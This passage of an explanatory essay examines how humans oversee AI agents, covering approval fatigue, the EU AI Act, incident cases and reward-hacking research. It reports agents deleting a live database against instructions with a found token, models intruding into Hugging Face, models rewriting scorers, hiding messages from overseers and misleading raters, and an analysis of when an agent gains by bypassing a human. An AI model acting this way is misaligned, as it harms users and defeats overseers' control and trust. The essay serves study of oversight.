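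These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from that choice. Turan alone labeled the actions and classed 83 of the 125 as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model shows how a stricter policy can backfire, but its percentages do not predict results for a real team.

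Its assumption about fresh reviewers also looks much too generous. They catch every dangerous action at first and still catch 20% when exhausted, and even that 20% is more than Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. A gate designed only to prevent fatigue would still let most dangerous actions through.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

European law will nevertheless rely on human reviewers for some of the most sensitive uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which leaves out many ordinary agents. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able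 to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Providers must supply the system in a way that lets them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

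None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

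The AI Act's clause on automation bias relies on people being aware of the bias, which is a weak remedy because research finds that training and instructions do not prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides the work of countering the bias between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that the Act also assumes a stable relation between human competence and what the machine can do. A rule that guarantees someone is able to intervene cannot ensure that they can still tell when they should.

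Green (2021) raised a more basic objection before the Act existed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government, such as the risk scores that judges consult before deciding whether to release a defendant. He found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies expect, and that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do it reliably. He argues that such rules are worse than useless because they make a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting the system by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior official who followed the algorithm's recommendation.

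A weak check is better than no check only if it changes nothing else. Suppose a gate stops 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands, and the company, reassured by the gate, gives the agent wider access. If the wider access leads to 16% more dangerous commands, the benefit of the gate is gone. Whether companies respond this way is an open question, and Green's examples come from courts and welfare offices, not from software agents.

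Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and approval. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to trust them without oversight. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would be rejected whether or not a person supervised it. The 1,053-tester experiment is the kind of evidence this proposal requires, and it is strong evidence against gates of the type it tested. Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system *effectively*. If regulators come to interpret that word as requiring measured catch rates, the Act would meet part of Green's objection.

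### Making an approval mean something

Users push back on plans far more than on commands, so one option is to have them approve plans instead. A plan shows the purpose of the work and how its steps fit together, which a single command does not. But approving a plan does not bind the agent to it, although developers often act as if it did. The software would have to enforce the plan, for example by asking again when the agent tries to use a folder, account or address that the plan did not mention. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing finished batches, where the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This too gives the reviewer context, but it suits only changes that can be held in a draft until they are reviewed.

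Another option is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox, a closed-off environment in which commands can't reach anything valuable, removes the need to ask about most of them, although Anthropic notes that someone has to configure it for each new capability. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but they might not make reviewers any more likely to expect a dangerous request. In the ten-agent company, a reviewer who sees only the irreversible actions gets 58 requests an hour. If one in a thousand of these is wrong, the reviewer will see a wrong one about once every 17 hours, or every two working days.

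Planting errors can partly offset this, since reviewers who know that drills occur have a reason to keep looking. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss a drill be given a break, a different task or retraining. Bainbridge warned that a related idea, artificially increasing a system's failures, would make operators lose trust in the system. Telling reviewers immediately after each drill that the error was planted might avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking individual reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers have a reason to game a catch rate that affects their pay.

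Software can make it harder to approve an action without thinking. It can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, ask them what assumption the approval rests on, or offer several courses of action instead of a yes and a no. These steps take time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Many users already switch approval prompts off, and adding such steps to every command would probably lead more of them to do so. The extra steps make sense only for the few actions where a mistake would do serious damage, and only where users can't turn them off on their own.

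Rotating reviewers and enforcing breaks is simpler, but the experiment suggests that this would at best keep everyone at roughly the early catch rate of 17%. It might help more to separate the roles of requester and approver. The person who approves an agent's request is usually the person who wants the task finished, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from approving it. That reviewer will know less about the task, however, so the request has to include more context.

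Anthropic has largely stopped relying on its users for routine approvals, but it still advises them to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. This leaves people with the rare, difficult decisions and takes away the easy ones that might have kept them in practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, might need the greatest investment in operator training for this reason. For process plants, she suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if management dismissed that idea.

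## Watching an agent and stopping it in time

Users who switch off approval prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it. The reviewer of the ten agents would let all 7,200 actions an hour run and step in when something looks wrong. To do that, the reviewer has to notice a change, understand what the agent is doing, decide that it is bad enough to stop, and stop the agent.

Delay at any of these steps adds to exposure, but a step can also fail completely. A person may not notice a harmful command that looks like the fifty before it, or that runs while they are at lunch. Someone who does notice may not understand the command, because its meaning depends on earlier steps that have scrolled off the screen. Deciding whether to stop the agent is hard when there is little evidence and stopping can itself do harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may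 leave them in a worse state than before it started. Finally, a stop command can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

### How users supervise in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. In data from late 2025 to early 2026, the median run lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute would usually come back to finished work. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. At one action every five seconds, a 45-minute run contains 540 actions.

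Users relied less on manual approval as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have switched to letting it work and stepping in when needed.

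That is plausible, but interruptions can become more frequent without supervision getting better. A user who approves every command can correct the agent by refusing one. With approvals off, the user has to interrupt to make the same correction, so interruptions can rise even while total corrections fall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Suppose 6% of a new user's runs go wrong and the user interrupts 5% of all runs, all of them faulty. Later, on harder tasks, 18% go wrong and the user interrupts 9%, again all faulty. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the share of faulty runs the user catches has fallen from five in six to half.

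Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that most interruptions were ordinary steering. In 32% of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the common reasons was that the agent was about to do damage, though Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups and the published list is not exhaustive. To judge the quality of supervision, we would need to know how many harmful actions nobody interrupted, which the study doesn't report.

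When Claude pauses on its own, its speed isn't a problem, because the person doesn't have to react while it is working. It pauses more often on complex tasks. In 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

People also seem to be less involved in complex work. When agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

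The estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which set the reviewer's workload in the ten-agent example, comes from the same data. Claude judged nearly a million actions one at a time, with limited knowledge of the systems around them. Sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible in any system, but whether a deletion is irreversible depends on the backups, which a single command usually doesn't show.

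### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the deletion took nine seconds, based on the account of the founder, Jer Crane.

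Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent that was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, which deleted the volume and the live data on it.

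When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. It also admitted breaking an explicit instruction never to run destructive commands without approval. The missing check and the broken instruction matter more than the agent's apology. An explanation that a model writes after being accused is weak evidence of why it acted.

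A person watching the screen would have had at most nine seconds to intervene. The command identified the volume only by a code, so they would also have needed to know that the code referred to live data. Once Railway had carried out the command, interrupting the agent would have saved nothing, so a person needed to decide before the agent sent it. The agent's instructions required it to ask first. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude often pauses to ask, but it did not do so here.

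Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. Railway's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens allowed almost any action, including deleting storage. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane has an obvious interest in stressing his suppliers' mistakes, and his own company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. But his criticisms are specific, and they explain how one wrong guess could do so much damage.

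More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS resumed work from a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which was likely to take weeks. A delay before deletion, or a way to undo it, would have helped far more than having a human react faster.

### Ten days at OpenAI

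People had days to react in July 2026, when several OpenAI models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability internally at the time. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test.

Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts. Fortune (2026) took the start and end of the intrusion from Hugging Face's report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave in August.

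| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Agent activity causes an outage inside OpenAI, which responds to it |
| 8 July | Unexpected agent activity resumes inside OpenAI |
| 9 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it publicly, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask about it |
| 19 July | OpenAI traces the activity in its own systems and starts to revoke credentials |
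| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again and learns that its own models were responsible |

The exact time of detection is less certain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The activity ended that Monday, 13 July, so Hugging Face probably noticed it that day or just before. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies connected their investigations.

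Hugging Face therefore took about four days from the start of the intrusion to stop it. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took ten days to trace the activity in its own systems and one more to learn whom it had affected. Earlier signs included unexpected agent behaviour in May and the outage in early July, both described in OpenAI's later technical report. The company noticed the outage and dealt with it, but evidently did not understand enough to prevent what followed.

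The agents took about 17,600 actions in roughly four days, or some 180 an hour, and most of the actions failed. Two people, each reviewing an action every 30 seconds around the clock, could have kept up if they had known where to look and could recognise what they saw. In practice, defenders had to find the records among everything else happening on two companies' systems. Hugging Face said that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", and it relied largely on its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion.

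OpenAI might notice trouble with a released product sooner than this case suggests, because it had deliberately left its usual deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It has since said that its monitoring of internal tests needs to improve. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that two outside research firms published their own findings on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more broadly from that summer's incidents that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and the dates in OpenAI's case support this.

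### Seconds to veto: the Patriot missile in 2003

Soldiers faced a similar task long before AI agents existed. The American Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode that fires at targets unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the system classified the plane as a missile flying towards the battery. The plane's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signal, most likely because of a power fault. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) says Patriot operators have only ten seconds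 to veto the computer's solution.

The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the soldiers had waited, because the system would have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little to check it against, because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they couldn't see the wider airspace. Even people who can check automated advice often don't. Cummings cites an experiment on automation bias in which 39 of 40 participants followed wrong advice that they could have verified.

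After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human decision. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that they kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them and not realising that this would let them fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, and one launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the plane for an Iraqi missile.

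An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had warned in 1992 about the automatic mode, considers the board's judgment hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The rarity of fatal errors helps to explain why the crews trusted the system. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the Pentagon, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The two aircraft shot down by mistake were about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 2 of the 11 engagements because real targets were so rare. An operator could see thousands of flights pass without a fatal error and still face a substantial chance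 that the next target was friendly.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less confident that this works because, like Bainbridge, he doubts that people can reliably monitor an automated system. He thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. After the second shooting, the Air Force required its own approval for every launch. The rule made further mistakes less likely, but it practically took Patriot out of the war because enemy missiles often arrive too quickly for such a check.

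The best argument for letting a Patriot battery fire unless someone objects is that its crew may die if they wait too long to respond to a real missile. That argument doesn't apply to most office agents. If PocketOS's agent had waited an hour for an answer, a routine task would have been delayed by an hour.

### Will an agent let people stop it?

So far, the people have been too late or too poorly informed, but a stop command also fails if the agent resists it. An agent has a reason to disable its off switch if being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

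*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which that reason disappears. In the paper's model, an agent is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to a human. The agent can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, and switching off is worth zero.

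Suppose the agent thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human always judges correctly, they block the action when it is harmful, so waiting for them has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, which equals the expected damage that the human prevents.

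In general, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value under the agent's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The incentive to ask depends on the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking, and if the human might wrongly refuse, it does better not to ask.

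It also depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Adults can also judge poorly, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Using that rate in the example gives the following values.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
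| Acts at once | 4.0 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 8.0 |
| Waits for someone who approves every good action and 86.4% of bad ones | 4.5 |
| Waits for someone who approves 90% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones | 3.7 |

With these numbers, the agent should bypass a reviewer who wrongly refuses more than about 7% of good actions. The paper's own model of human error is more favorable to oversight, because its human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

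The larger assumption is that the agent aims at the human's benefit and knows it may be wrong about what that is. Training on text and ratings does not guarantee either. The agent at PocketOS treated a guess as certain, and an agent that does this has no reason to ask the human.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that starts out indifferent to its off switch could still learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the trip itself, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outside boxes brought in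 first. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of the learning method. Many methods keep an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received, r, plus a discounted estimate for the next situation:

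- Q-learning moves it towards r + γ × (the estimate for the *best* next action).
- Sarsa moves it towards r + γ × (the estimate for the *actual* next action).

Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually takes next, including when a person forces it to stop, so it gradually learns that some places lead to interruptions. Q-learning ignores the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions, and that Sarsa becomes so if it updates on the action it would have chosen itself.

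The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so during training some presses of the button must have no effect, with that share shrinking towards zero. Under one schedule in the paper, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. The paper also assumes that the designers have specified the right reward, and leaves open whether the result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, which include much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models.

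### When the signal comes late

Both theories assume that the signal arrives in time. In the off-switch game, the agent waits for as long as the human needs. Orseau and Armstrong state that their probabilities describe what happens after somebody presses the button, not whether anybody presses it.

Suppose the earlier example has a deadline, and the human judges perfectly but answers in time only with probability t. If the agent goes ahead when it hears nothing, waiting is worth 8t + 4(1 − t), which is never less than the 4 it would get by acting at once. The agent therefore has no reason to resist the off switch, but the switch gives little protection if most answers come late. When one answer in four arrives in time, the chance of a harmful action falls only from 20% to 15%.

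If the agent must stop when no answer comes, no harmful action gets through, but waiting is worth only 8t, where t is the share of answers that arrive in time. When t is below half, waiting is worth less than the 4 the agent would get by bypassing the human, so an agent free to choose would do better to bypass. A slow supervisor can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a reason to avoid supervision. Besanson's rule of refusing when no answer comes would still work if software outside the agent enforces it.

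A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This removes its incentive to disable the stop button, but it also leaves the agent no reason to slow down before a risky step so that a person can review it.

An agent that accepts a late stop is still useful when the harm is ongoing. Stopping the July intrusion after one day instead of four could have prevented most of the 17,600 actions, if they were spread evenly. At PocketOS, the database was gone within nine seconds, so even a perfectly obedient agent would have stopped too late to save it.

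Obedience can also help people intervene sooner. If stopping an agent takes little work and doesn't teach it to avoid its supervisors, they can pause it on a weak suspicion and then investigate. They don't have to understand the problem first, but someone still has to notice a reason for suspicion.

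## Recorded cases of systems exploiting their measures

When a system exploits its measure, the number people are watching looks good, so they have little reason to be suspicious. In each recorded case, it therefore matters how somebody discovered the exploit, and whether looking for longer would have been enough to find it.

### A boat race and a robot hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average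 it scored 20% higher than human players. Anyone watching the game could see the problem, but someone who saw only the scores would have thought the agent raced very well.

Having people judge the behaviour itself can avoid this kind of mistake, but a system can also mislead the people judging it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF, in which a person watches pairs of short video clips and picks the one closer to the goal. In one task, the agent was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand, but it put the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

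More time with that clip would not have helped the raters much, because it showed only a flat picture from a single angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The same project shows how little of an agent's behaviour its raters may see. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took one person less than an hour. The robot built up about 70 hours of experience, and the reward model scored nearly all of it in the person's place.

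### Evaluators with three minutes

The robot hand fooled people because of where the camera happened to be. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on ratings would also make a language model's mistakes more convincing.

In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers wanted correct answers. They recruited 35 people with experience of this kind of reading, gave them the passage and the model's argument, and allowed three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 16 minutes to read at the average adult speed of 5.3 tokens a second, so the evaluators had to accept much of the argument without checking it.

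In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models: a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed the problem's full set of tests, which averaged 34 tests.

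| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised human approval by 6 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With the specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

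Evaluators still used their full three minutes on the reading task after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy. The model's answers had changed. Before training, its argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the training had rewarded the model for passing that kind of test. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

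Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment doesn't measure how much raters would have gained from extra time. In the reading task, people working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so a patient reader can find them. But the specific reward model was also trained on the judgments of unhurried raters, and the problem still arose in training. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

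The models were small and are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The result is still the clearest evidence that a model can learn to exploit people's limited attention, even when nobody designs the training to produce deception. It also casts doubt on one technical remedy, a probe that reads a model's internal activity. Such a probe detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly in earlier work, but a similar one did little better than chance on these models.

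### The GPT-4o update

Seven months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI wanted helpful answers that followed its published rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

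| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem and about two more to remove it. That is quick for a large company, but its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, even a small harm per conversation can add up to a large one in three days.

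OpenAI could have avoided the delay entirely, because some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. But the model did well on automated evaluations, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

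A few experienced people who had spent time with the model noticed something was wrong, but the company set their judgement aside in favour of a proxy, so human slowness alone doesn't explain this case. A longer user trial would probably have produced more evidence that users liked being flattered. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

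*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stranger and more harmless example. OpenAI wanted to give its models a "nerdy" personality and built a reward model to score it. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, which also learned to mention the creatures.

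### Agents that exploit their tests

A chatbot can influence a rater only through what it writes, but an agent with access to a computer can also change whatever measures it. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, gives several examples from tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software timed the program and compared its output with the known answer. o3's program searched the running software for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that answer. It also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so it appeared to be correct and to take almost no time. In another task, o3 changed how the scoring software tested whether two values were equal, so that any answer matched.

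METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the first task followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so these cases weren't misunderstandings. Plainly asking for honest work was not enough to stop the cheating either. In results that Rogero reproduces, METR ran the model 20 times on a separate task with each of several prompts. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences between prompts mean little.

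METR found the cheating in two ways. Where a task had no maximum score, staff looked for suspiciously high results and read those runs. Where scores couldn't exceed 1, a cheat could get the same score as an honest success, so staff had another model search the transcripts and then checked what it flagged. METR also compared the methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitoring model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. If the methods miss cases independently, these counts imply about six cases in all, one of which neither method found. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and both methods might miss a cheat that raised the score only a little in ordinary-looking code. METR thinks its counts may be much too low.

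More recent agents often look up the answer instead of altering the scorer. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit in which Cursor, the maker of the coding agent in the PocketOS case, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software problems. The test was meant to measure whether the model could solve the problems, but the score depended on the finished code. Cursor's auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution. The code in those runs may have been good, but the score did not measure problem-solving.

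Rogero also describes the longest delay in detection among these cases. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software. At first they used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had administrator rights. The company learned of this only when the system crashed in early July, shortly before the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI withdrew the access and repaired the weaknesses, but continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training during this period rewarded the models for cooperating on exploits. If so, the delay strengthened the behaviour as well as letting the damage spread.

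### Twenty-five scenarios

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Two newer Google models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats.

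In one scenario, an agent was meant to free up space in storage shared by several teams, without disrupting their work. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A simple check would measure only free space, so a user who relied on it would have been satisfied until the other team complained.

Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how cheating varies between them. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the others would score 8.0%, and so would a model that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. If a company knew which tasks the first model cheats on, it could avoid using the model for them, but it would have to check the second model's work on every task.

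### Cheating that spreads

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and reuse one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads from one agent to another.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid wanted correct code or an honest report, but the system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. An agent could get that label only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then checked them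 without knowing each agent's experimental group.

Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

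Late corrections achieved little, which is the most worrying finding for human oversight. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. In another, the record showed an accepted cheat followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the agent responsible. This cut copying from 96% to 68%. Timing also mattered for warnings from honest teammates. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

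Like the late warning, a human auditor who reads the record an hour later comes too late. At one action every five seconds, each of the other agents has taken 720 actions by then. One agent has gamed the automatic check, the human check is too slow, and each failure makes the other worse.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

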